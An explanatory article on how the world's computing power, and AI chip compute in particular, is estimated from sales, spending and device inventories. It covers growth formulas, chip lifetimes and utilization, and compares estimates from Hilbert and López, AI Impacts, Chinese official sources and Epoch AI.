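# Estimating total computing power from hardware sales, compared with measuring the compute that AI uses

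## What is being estimated, and the arithmetic behind it

Compute, or computing power, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Developers need it to train models and for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Anyone forecasting AI therefore has to estimate how much compute will be available for it in a given year. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated how fast the world's AI-relevant compute would grow from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on that work and projects the world total to 2031 from past growth, supply bottlenecks and announced data centers.

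Sales figures are a convenient starting point because they are public, frequent and long-running. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the chip industry's statistics body, offers four decades of semiconductor billings as a free download, with data up to September 2026. WSTS's *Historical Billings Report* (2025) describes the tables as monthly and split by four world regions. A fuller subscriber version covers more than 200 product lines, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its computing hardware revenue every quarter, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes, though chip companies seldom disclose exact unit sales.

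A forecaster with such a series can convert revenue into devices, multiply the number of devices by the speed of each, and extend the growth rate. But revenue is measured in dollars, and the forecaster wants to estimate an amount of arithmetic. The conversion involves several different quantities, and the forecaster can easily apply one quantity's growth rate to another by mistake.

### Devices, speed, stock and work

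The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Speed is the number of these operations per second, or FLOP/s. A total in FLOP and a speed in FLOP/s are different quantities, like miles and miles per hour.

The number of devices is the least informative thing to count, because AI chips, the processors built or mainly sold for AI work in data centers, vary enormously in speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, publishes quarterly sales estimates. It estimates that in the first quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s, a chip it had slowed down for the Chinese market, and about 329,000 H100s and H200s. There were more H20s, but together they had only a sixth of the total speed of the H100s and H200s. Nvidia also sold an estimated 521,000 of its newer B200s that quarter, which together had four times the total speed of the H100s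 and H200s.

The mix can also shift quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs (Google's own AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip shipped was about a fifth faster than three months earlier. Counting devices would have missed that part of the growth.

Speed in these estimates nearly always means peak performance, a chip's theoretical maximum speed for a stated number format. The format is how many bits represent each number (32, 16, 8 or 4). Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed, so a figure in FLOP/s that doesn't state the format is ambiguous by a factor of two or more.

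A common way around this is to count in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8 bits by that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Both speeds use the same number format, so the choice of format mostly cancels out. Epoch still calls the measure an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification. Dean also counts in H100e but converts what he calls processing performance, so his totals may not exactly match Epoch's.

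The stock is the combined speed of all the hardware in existence at a given date. New capacity is the combined speed of the hardware sold or delivered in a period, which adds to the stock. Readers confuse the two because both are speeds and both are commonly given in H100e.

Work done is the total number of FLOP performed over a period. Examples are a model's training compute, which is all the FLOP used to train it, and all the inference a company runs in a month. The stock of computing power limits how much work can be done in that period, but the actual amount can be far below the limit.

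### From yearly sales to a stock

Any estimate of the stock from sales uses some version of one identity:

Stock = sum over all past years of (units sold in the year × speed per unit × share of those units still in service)

Units sold times speed per unit is the new capacity of that year. Let C be the new capacity of the latest year, and suppose that new capacity has grown by the same factor G every year for a long time. The previous year's new capacity was then C/G, that of the year before it C/G², and so on back. If no hardware ever leaves service, the stock is

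Stock = C × (1 + 1/G + 1/G² + 1/G³ + …) = C × G/(G − 1)

The bracket is a geometric series, which has a finite sum when G is above 1. The ratio of the stock to the latest year's sales is therefore G/(G − 1), which depends only on the growth factor.

The ratio of the total stock to the latest year's sales depends on how fast sales grow. Epoch fitted a trend of 3.3x a year to AI chip sales from 2022 to 2025, a rate at which sales double about every seven months. At that rate, the stock is only 1.4 times the latest year's sales. At 1.25x a year, where sales double about every three years, it is 5 times. The slower rate is the top of the range that AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, derived for all the world's computing hardware between 2007 and 2015. AI Impacts has since marked that estimate as out of date.

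Real sales never grow this smoothly, so the formula needs checking against data. The central estimates in Epoch's quarterly table add up to about 16.5 million H100e sold from the start of 2022 to September 2025, including about 11.6 million in the last four quarters. The ratio of the two is 1.43, almost exactly what the formula gives for 3.3x growth. The agreement is partly luck, because growth was uneven over those years and the table has no entries before 2024 for any maker but Nvidia and Google. Still, it suggests that a smooth curve is good enough for rough estimates.

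The formula implies that, for given current sales, faster past growth means a smaller stock, because earlier years contributed less. If the industry sells 1 million H100e in a year, the stock is 5 million H100e if sales had been growing at 1.25x a year, but 1.4 million if they had been growing at 3.3x. AI Impacts, which worked from a single year's spending on hardware, pointed this out and called it counterintuitive. If both growth rates continue, the faster-growing stock overtakes the slower one in the second year. A forecaster who revises the growth rate upward should therefore raise the projection and lower the estimate of today's stock. Changing the growth rate while holding the starting stock fixed is an error unless separate evidence supports that stock.

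The growth rates of the stock and of new capacity also need separate labels, because they can differ unless growth is perfectly steady. Epoch presents its 3.3x figure in the headline as growth in total available computing capacity, but fits the trend line to the capacity sold each quarter.

Once sales growth changes, the two rates part. With no retirements, the stock grows over a year by a factor of

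1 + (new capacity this year ÷ stock at the end of last year)

Suppose sales have grown 3.3x a year for a long time and then slow to 2.5x, roughly the pace that Epoch AI reports for quarterly additions since 2024. The stock still grows 2.7x in the first year of slower sales and 2.6x in the second, so its growth slows more gradually than that of sales. Something similar seems to have happened in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled that year while new capacity grew 2.7x. Someone who took the tripling as the growth rate of sales would have projected too much production for 2026, even if every figure were correct.

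### When lifetimes matter

So far nothing has worn out. To bring in retirement, suppose that every chip serves for exactly L years and then leaves service at once. The series then stops after L terms:

Stock = C × G/(G − 1) × (1 − 1/G^L)

Doubling the life from three years to six multiplies the stock by 1 + 1/G³. The extra hardware is three years older than the hardware already counted, so its total capacity is smaller by a factor of G³. The table gives the stock as a multiple of the latest year's new capacity.

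| Growth factor per year | No retirement | 3-year life | 6-year life | Gain from doubling the life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 51% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 13% |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 6% |
| 3.3 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 3% |

When computing power grows 3.3x a year, chip lifetime hardly affects the estimate of the total stock, so Epoch AI can leave retirements out of its sales data even though it estimates a chip's typical life at anywhere from three to six years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced cumulative sales of more than 15 million H100e and presented the data as a picture of the world's stock. In the identity, this sets the share still in service to 100% for every year.

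Epoch defends the choice by noting that the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. With sales growing 3.3x a year, the formula puts their share at 91%. At 1.25x a year, the share would be 36%, too small to support the argument.

AI Impacts made its estimate in that period of slower growth, and the result depended heavily on how long it assumed hardware lasts. It multiplied one year's purchases by three, assuming hardware lasts about three years. That multiplier is exact only if purchases do not grow. With growth of 25% a year it should be 2.4, and AI Impacts noted that its shortcut overestimated the amount of hardware. It also said it had no strong basis for assuming three years. With a six-year life and the same growth, the multiplier would have been 3.7.

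Chip lifetimes matter little in AI data because sales are growing rapidly. If growth in AI chip sales slowed to 25% a year, the age at which owners switch off old chips would become one of the largest uncertainties in estimates of the stock.

### From the stock to work done

A stock of chips does nothing until someone installs it, powers it and gives it a task. A second identity covers this step:

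Work done = stock × time × share switched on × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak performance that a working system achieves on a real task. It is always below 100%, often far below, and it varies by task. The share of chips switched on also differs from the share still in service, because a chip that has left the factory and is waiting for a data center counts toward the stock but does no computing.

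One H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a stock of 1 million H100e could perform at most 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. As an illustration with round numbers, if 80% of the stock is switched on and utilization is 40%, the work done is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If 60% is switched on and utilization is 30%, the work done is 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a drop of almost half with the same sales figures.

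The stock in this identity has to be the average over the period, which is well below the year-end value when growth is fast. A stock that grows smoothly to 3.3 times its starting size during a year averages 58% of its final size, while one that grows to 1.25 times averages 90%. Multiplying the December stock by twelve months therefore overstates the year's work by about 70% in the fast case and 12% in the slow one.

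Sales data can also include chips that are not yet running. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cautions that its figures for the chipmaker AMD reflect chips produced and sold, which may not yet be running in customers' data centers. Epoch puts cumulative sales of AI chips at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to come online, about 16 million H100e were running at that date, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million.

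Faster growth makes retirement matter less, but it makes delays between sale and use matter more. With a three-month delay, about a quarter of the stock is not yet running at 3.3x annual growth, compared with only about 5% at 1.25x. When sales grow fast, an estimator can safely ignore the old chips but has to account for the newest ones, which make up most of the total and are the least likely to be running.

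### Kinds of evidence

Inventories of all computers and estimates from hardware spending are best suited to estimating how much computing hardware of every sort exists. AI chip sales databases cover only AI hardware, and show how much the industry has produced and how fast that is growing. Researchers count installed systems to learn where hardware is and who runs it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) is one such count, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Estimates of training compute measure the work that went into a particular model, in FLOP. Estimates of developers' compute, such as those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, measure how much capacity the leading AI companies use for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips.

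## Inventories of all computers, and estimates from spending

The broadest counts of computing power are meant to cover every computer in the world, down to the chips inside microwave ovens. The best known is *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007. Several researchers later used its 2007 results as a starting point for estimating the world total.

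### The inventory for 1986 to 2007

For each class of device, Hilbert and López estimated the number of installed units and the speed of a typical one, multiplied the two, and added up the classes. López and Hilbert (2012), in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*, call the result "maximum installed capacity". It is a stock that counts every device at full speed, even if it is switched off. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, list about 300 sources for computation alone, including the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers and old collections of benchmark results.

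They sorted the devices into two groups. General-purpose computers are machines whose users decide what to run: personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers are built into another product and do one job. They include digital signal processors in CD players and modems, microcontrollers in cars and household appliances, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which in those years mostly drew images on screens.

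Hilbert and López describe their inventory of the general-purpose group as complete. For the application-specific group, they counted only the three kinds of chip just named, because these were enough to show that this group was larger and that its lead was growing. The combined totals therefore leave out an unknown amount of hardware. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from these totals.

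| Year | Combined capacity (instructions per second) | Growth per year since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 730 tera (7.3 × 10¹⁴) | |
| 1993 | 22.5 peta (2.25 × 10¹⁶) | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 exa (1.8 × 10¹⁸) | 87% |
| 2007 | 196 exa (1.96 × 10²⁰) | 95% |

From 1986 to 2007, general-purpose capacity grew 61% a year and application-specific capacity grew 86%. (The first paper reported 58% for general-purpose capacity, but Hilbert and López later updated the underlying data.) The general-purpose share of total capacity fell from 41% to 3%, and by 2007 application-specific chips had about 32 times the capacity of all general-purpose computers combined.

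The world's computers could carry out either 6 × 10¹⁸ or 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in 2007, depending on whether graphics chips and microcontrollers count as computers. Both figures come from the same inventory, and better data would not bring them closer because they differ in what they count. The choice matters for AI because the general-purpose series leaves out graphics chips, the hardware on which AI later came to depend. Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs, and graphics chips had already overtaken microcontrollers as the largest contributor to the broader total in the mid-1990s.

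In 2007, personal computers made up 66% of the general-purpose group's installed capacity and game consoles another 25%. Servers and mainframes made up 3%, and supercomputers well under 1%. The trend in this group therefore mostly reflected what households bought, which is a poor guide to how much computing power an AI developer could get.

Hilbert and López's totals are in instructions per second, while AI computing power is measured in FLOP/s. They chose instructions because statistics in that unit go back to the 1980s, and they say they had no theoretical reason to prefer it. Manufacturers and testers rated GPUs and supercomputers in FLOP/s, so Hilbert and López had to convert those ratings, and the largest part of their 2007 total depends on the conversion factor. Later researchers converted the totals back to FLOP/s by treating one instruction as roughly one FLOP, which is accurate enough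 for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Installed capacity is also a poor measure of how much computing is done. Hilbert and López multiplied general-purpose capacity by the hours that people reported using each kind of machine, and found that use came to between 6% and 9% of installed capacity. Even that overstates the computing done, because a computer is idle much of the time that someone is using it.

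### Projecting the inventory forward

Hilbert's website lists later updates for storage and telecommunications but none for computation, so anyone who wanted a newer total had to extend the old one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, hired Vipul Naik to collect the available data because it wanted to answer questions such as how much computation a government could restrict, and how quickly. MIRI's *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)* (2014) describes the work as a "quick and dirty" starting point for later research.

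Naik (2014) gave a "guesstimate" that the world's computers were performing 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP/s. He estimated that they could perform 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s if all of them ran at full capacity, but said this would use a prohibitive amount of energy.

The second range is exactly 100 times the first, and this multiplication looks like a mistake. Naik treated the 2007 inventory as an estimate of computations actually carried out, so he made an allowance for idle machines. But Hilbert and López had already counted every machine as if it ran at full speed. If his projection started from their total, the allowance counts the idle capacity twice.

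AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* also argued that the world could not have afforded that much hardware, an objection that does not depend on how Naik got his numbers. The cheapest computing hardware that AI Impacts knew of in April 2015 cost about $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). The low end of Naik's range, 10²² FLOP/s, is 10¹³ GFLOP/s, which would cost $30 trillion. Over a three-year life, that is $10 trillion a year. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, was about $80 trillion, so hardware would have taken about 13% of it. The high end of the range would have taken 13 times gross world product.

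A longer hardware life would not make the low end plausible, because old hardware adds little to a fast-growing stock. If the stock grows 86% in a year and nothing is retired, 46% of the year-end stock must be bought that year. For a stock of 10²² FLOP/s, those purchases would cost about $14 trillion, more than AI Impacts' own figure. The real cost would have been even higher, because the check used the price of the cheapest hardware.

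Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, tripled Naik's range to update it to 2016 and calculated that the hardware would be worth between $100 trillion and $10,000 trillion, compared with total global wealth of about $250 trillion. She also asked whether big projects might get their computing much more cheaply, but Titan, a large supercomputer that ran on GPUs, did not seem to be cheaper per computation than the chips inside it.

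Most usefully, she ran the same test on the 2007 inventory. Computing hardware then cost about half a cent per million instructions per second, so the whole stock was worth around $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's world product, which is plausible. The problem is therefore mainly in Naik's additions to the inventory, which were the growth since 2007 and the allowance for idle machines.

The wrong growth rate alone can make an estimate badly wrong. The table extends 2 × 10²⁰ from 2007 to 2014 at three rates and applies AI Impacts' cost of $1 per GFLOP/s per year to each result. The rates of 61% and 86% are the historical rates for the two groups of devices, and 25% is the top of the range that AI Impacts later inferred.

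| Growth per year | Growth over seven years | FLOP/s in 2014 | Annual cost | Share of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.8x | 9.5 × 10²⁰ | $0.95 trillion | 1% |
| 61% | 28x | 5.6 × 10²¹ | $5.6 trillion | 7% |
| 86% | 77x | 1.5 × 10²² | $15 trillion | 19% |

The totals start from the same point, but after seven years the highest is 16 times the lowest. Growing each group at its own rate gives almost the same total as applying 86% growth to everything, because the general-purpose group was already too small to make much difference. Growth of 86% is enough to reach the bottom of Naik's range, but the resulting total already fails the cost check. Reaching 10²³ or 10²⁴ also requires the extra allowance for idle capacity.

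### Dividing spending by price

Hilbert and López say that instead of counting devices, researchers can multiply total spending by the performance that a dollar buys. They say the choice of method usually depends on which records are available. AI Impacts had no census of devices for 2015, so it based its estimate on spending.

AI Impacts estimated that worldwide spending on hardware in 2015 was between $300 billion and $1,500 billion. At $3 per GFLOP/s, that would buy 1 × 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. AI Impacts multiplied this by three, its shortcut for estimating the total stock from one year's purchases, to get 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It then adjusted for flaws in the shortcut and in the price, since many buyers pay more than the lowest price, though prices had fallen a little since April. On balance, it thought the true figure was lower by less than a factor of four, so it reduced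 the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The spending figure is the weakest input. AI Impacts took it mainly from Statista, a company that resells market statistics, which gave $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. It is implausible that spending more than doubled in a year, so the two numbers presumably cover different sets of products, but AI Impacts could not find out how they differed. Uncertainty about what "hardware" includes accounts for a factor of five in the final answer.

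The new lower bound was also below the 2 × 10²⁰ that Hilbert and López had found for 2007. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that the world's computing power had shrunk, so it raised the lower bound to match their figure. Its published range for the end of 2015 is 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Only the upper end is based on spending, since the lower end is the 2007 inventory with no growth added.

This result implied that total capacity had grown by a factor of between 1 and 7.5 over what AI Impacts counted as nine years, or 0% to 25% a year. In the previous two decades, the capacity of the two groups of devices had grown by 61% and 86% a year. AI Impacts called such a large slowdown surprising. It suggested that prices might have begun falling more slowly or that people might have cut their spending on hardware, but said it didn't know. It also said that Hilbert and López might have overestimated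 capacity in 2007.

The low growth estimate could also result from comparing two different methods. The 2007 figure comes from an inventory of devices, measured in instructions per second, that includes the cheap chips in cars and household appliances. The 2015 figure is spending divided by the price of a GPU. Any difference between the methods therefore distorts the growth rate. If the inventory method gives totals three times as high as the spending method, the true growth factor over those years is up to 22 instead of 7.5, or about 41% a year. Nobody has applied both methods to the same year with the same list of devices, so the size of this error is unknown. The 0% at the bottom of the range has even less support, because AI Impacts produced it by assumption when it raised the lower bound.

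A later estimate gives some reason to doubt the slowdown. In *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) multiplied the number of devices by their average speed for 1971 and 2023, and found that the world's supply of computing had grown by about 60% a year. They counted mainframes and minicomputers for 1971, and PCs, mobile devices and servers for 2023. If growth had fallen to 25% a year after 2007, it would have to have averaged 79% before then to produce that result, well above the 61% in the inventory for general-purpose computers. This is only weak evidence, because two snapshots 52 years apart cannot show when growth slowed, and Azhar and colleagues do not list graphics cards or AI chips among the devices.

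In a notice at the top of the 2016 page, AI Impacts warns that the contents are out of date and may have been wrong even for 2015, given information it had not yet incorporated. The range therefore should not be used as a baseline for a projection, nor the 0% to 25% as a measured growth rate.

### Graphics chips in 2023

The notice refers readers to a narrower estimate, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which puts the total at 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 × 10²¹ to 7.77 × 10²¹. Counting only GPUs and Google's TPUs avoids the earlier problem with microcontrollers and game consoles. AI Impacts still divided spending by price, but this time did so year by year and allowed for hardware that had worn out.

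The spending figures came from consulting firms' reports on the size of the GPU market between 2017 and 2022. The full reports are behind paywalls, so AI Impacts could not check their methods or exactly what they cover. A sample from one report mentioned revenue from integrated graphics, including Apple's. Apple doesn't sell its integrated graphics separately, so the report probably counts the graphics hardware inside phones and laptops.

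AI Impacts converted dollars into computing speed using a trend in 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had fitted to a dataset of GPUs in 2022. Its figures for how long GPUs last were close to guesswork. The central estimate uses an average of six years, based on anecdotes about graphics cards. The low estimate uses three years, based on a study of the GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, and the high estimate includes every GPU sold since 2010.

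The low case also combines the price trend for machine-learning GPUs with a market that stops growing after 2022, and the high case combines the most favourable price trend with continued exponential growth. The two cases are therefore extremes, since every assumption in each case shifts the estimate in the same direction, and the range between them has no stated probability.

TPUs account for less than 1% of the estimated total. Google had disclosed a capacity of 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for one data center in Oklahoma, and AI Impacts assumed that the other six sites with TPUs each had as many chips. That gave 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

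As a sanity check, AI Impacts calculated that training Google's language model PaLM, which took 64 days, had used about 0.01% of the world's GPU and TPU capacity, and found this plausible. This is a weak check, because the share would be 0.03% at the bottom of the range of estimated capacity and 0.006% at the top, and neither looks absurd.

For the same quarter, Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's data-center chips is about 1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, one-fourth of AI Impacts' central estimate. Most of the gap comes from scope, since AI Impacts also counted gaming cards, laptops and apparently phones. Putting both estimates in the same number format would widen the gap. AI Impacts rated GPUs at 32 bits, while Epoch used a shorter format, at which data-center chips are much faster, so converting Epoch's figure to 32 bits would shrink it. The two estimates don't contradict each other, but their ratio is not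 Nvidia's share of the world's GPU capacity.

*How are compute assets distributed in the world*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much an estimate depends on which devices it excludes. It starts from the about 12 million graphics cards that Nvidia and AMD shipped in one year, leaving out laptop chips. At 20 trillion FLOP/s for a typical card at 16 bits, five years of shipments come to less than 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is below even the low case for 2023, although the post uses a shorter number format, which should have made its total larger.

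Dropping consumer devices lowers the total more. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a 2023 newsletter article, covers only the 500 fastest supercomputers and the public cloud. Excluding that year's new chips, its total is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 64 bits, less than a hundredth of AI Impacts' estimate for the same year. Half of that 3 × 10¹⁹ comes from an assumption of 30 million cloud servers, which the article calls "a wild guess really". A reader objected in the comments that Chinese officials claimed 197 exaFLOP/s (1.97 × 10²⁰) for China alone.

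### Official and industry totals

China publishes more of these totals than any other country in the sources discussed here, because its government sets targets for them. A national plan translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls for more than 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025, with 35% of it meant for AI, officially called "intelligent" computing power.

One influential method comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) estimates general-purpose capacity from servers only, leaving out PCs, phones and all other users' devices. In Hilbert and López's inventory for 2007, servers and mainframes made up only 3% of general-purpose capacity. A total that followed CAICT's rule would therefore have been about 30 times smaller than theirs that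 year, even with perfect data.

The narrower scope is an advantage for studying AI, because developers don't train large models on office PCs. But the Chinese totals have their own problem, which is visible when they are listed by date.

| Date | "Intelligent" capacity in China (exaFLOP/s) | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
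| 2024 | 725 | IDC and Inspur |
| June 2025 | 788 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports the first figure as part of a national total of 280 exaFLOP/s. The second comes from the market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, according to the journalist Gu Yekai (谷业凯). The third is from a deputy minister's speech, quoted in the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). The last is from *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT).

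The jump in the ministry's figures must reflect a change of definition. Taken literally, they mean that AI capacity grew almost ninefold in six months, to nearly three times the country's entire computing power at the start. The organisers of the conference where the deputy minister spoke put the growth of total computing power at about 30% a year. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the 788 exaFLOP/s as 16-bit, and the new official figure is consistent with growth from IDC's 725. The ministry had probably rated the same chips at a longer number format before. That can easily account for a factor of eight, because on The Chip Letter's figures one H100 is nearly 30 times as fast with its specialised AI circuits as it is at 64 bits.

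Treating the first and last rows as one series would imply that Chinese AI capacity grew 18-fold in 2025. Even the last two rows are hard to reconcile with IDC's forecast of 1,037 exaFLOP/s for that year. If the newest figure is also measured at 16-bit precision, it corresponds to about 1.6 million H100s, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

The World Bank reports servers, top-500 supercomputers and data-center megawatts separately. By its count, high-income countries hosted 86% of those supercomputers in June 2025 and 97% of their capacity, but 77% of the capacity of co-location data centers, which rent space to many companies. A single total would hide these differences and require inventing a conversion between the measures.

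Estimates of the computing power of all the world's computers have become very casual. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (2026) estimates his own share of the world's computing power. He puts his computers at 100 trillion operations per second and the world total at 10²², and offers the figures only as a rough anchor. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e for the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 comes to about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s at 8 bits, four times DeLong's total for all computers.

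## AI chip sales inferred from company accounts

Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e is also an estimate, though it has far more evidence behind it than DeLong's rough anchor. Chip makers seldom disclose unit sales, and the revenue they report usually covers more than AI chips. Nvidia's data-center revenue includes networking equipment, and AMD reports its AI chips and server processors as one figure. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centers, so their accounts show no chip sales.

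An estimator therefore has to divide revenue by price. This requires knowing how much of the revenue came from AI chips, which models it came from, and what buyers paid. The accounts omit this information or give only indirect evidence of it.

### The Nvidia estimate of early 2025

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the combined speed of all Nvidia data-center chips in service. It took the total spent on chips from Nvidia's accounts and the mix of chips from its own dataset of known AI clusters.

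1. For each month, Epoch counted the chips of each model that started work in the known clusters, and removed clusters that their owners had since replaced.
2. It multiplied each count by a price. It started from the launch price and assumed a fall of 30% a year.
3. It moved Nvidia's revenue forward by three months to allow for the delay between sale and use.
4. It treated 80% of data-center revenue as spending on chips. The known clusters accounted for only about 20% of spending, so Epoch scaled up their chip counts until they matched the revenue, assuming that the unknown clusters had the same mix.
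5. It multiplied the number of chips of each model by that model's peak speed at 16 bits.
6. It deducted failed chips, assuming an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

Covering only 20% of spending sounds like a fatal weakness, but the algebra shows otherwise. For one quarter, let R be the revenue from chips, and let n, p and f be the number, price and speed of each model in the known clusters. The scaling factor is R ÷ Σ(n × p), so

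New capacity = R × Σ(n × f) ÷ Σ(n × p)

The fraction is the average speed that a dollar bought in the known clusters. If Epoch had found half as many clusters with the same mix of chips, both sums would have halved and the result would have stayed the same. A wrong price or an unrepresentative mix can distort the result. The dataset concentrates on sites with at least 1,500 H100e, whose owners may buy newer chips than smaller customers do.

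The estimate was 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, or about 4 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 3.6 × 10²¹ to 4.7 × 10²¹. Chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, made up 77% of the total. Epoch also changed its assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternatives tried | Resulting total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price | 30% | 10% to 40% | 3 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²¹ |
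| Delay from sale to operation | 3 months | 1 and 6 months | 3 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²¹ |
| Average chip life | 5 years | 3 and 9 years | 3 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10²¹ |
| Largest known cluster in each quarter | Included | Left out | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Period for matching spending to revenue | Quarter | Year | 4 × 10²¹ |

The growth rate stayed between 2.1x and 2.4x a year, which supports Epoch's conclusion that its results were not very sensitive to these choices. The conclusion holds less well for the total, which was 3 × 10²¹ in several tests, below the bottom of the published interval. That interval is too narrow because Epoch produced it by resampling the known clusters 500 times while holding every other assumption fixed. It therefore reflects uncertainty about which clusters Epoch happened to know about, but not about prices or delays. A range of 3 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²¹ is more realistic, though it still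 allows for only one wrong assumption at a time.

The 80% share was also an approximation. In Epoch's later table of Nvidia's revenue, computing accounts for 82% of data-center revenue in the year to January 2024 and 89% in the following year.

### A separate method for each maker

Epoch released a much broader database on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The first version covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch later added the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. The first published total was over 15 million H100e. That much hardware would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data center.

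Epoch uses a different method for each maker, because each one discloses different things.

| Maker | How Epoch estimates the quantity | Data begin |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported computing revenue, divided by prices from press and analyst reports | 2022 |
| Google | Spending with its supplier Broadcom, divided by an estimated price | Late 2022 |
| AMD | An estimated share of data-center revenue, divided by reported prices | 2024 |
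| Amazon | The company's own statement about one chip model | 2024 |
| Huawei | Unit estimates by outside analysts | 2024 |
| Cambricon | Unit sales in its annual report, minus small chips for other uses | 2024 |

For Nvidia, the new method replaced the weakest assumptions of the 2025 estimate. Epoch AI now takes the mix of chip models from what Nvidia tells investors, rather than from known clusters. It also no longer assumes a fixed yearly fall in price. In a later analysis of value for money, Epoch AI priced the H100 and H200 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year.

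The estimate for Google takes more steps. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year and said that custom processors made up roughly 65% to 70% of it. That comes to about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, so Epoch attributes the remaining $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch totals the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at 50% to 65% of the selling price. For the TPUv7 this gives about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

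The mix of models matters even more for Google's total. Three weeks after the launch, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a revision based on expert feedback that Google's suppliers switch from one TPU generation to the next faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised Epoch's estimates of the number of TPUs by 5% and their cost by 3%, but of their computing power by 36%, because Epoch now assumed that more of the chips were newer, faster models.

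Bookkeeping errors can also make estimates wrong. Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e, or around 5%, from the total in its separate dataset on chip ownership in April 2026, according to that dataset's *Changelog*. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals where possible, most of which extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Their width varies by maker, and the interval for a typical Nvidia entry is narrower. The interval for Google's TPUv5e in the third quarter of 2024 runs from 216,000 to 535,000 chips.

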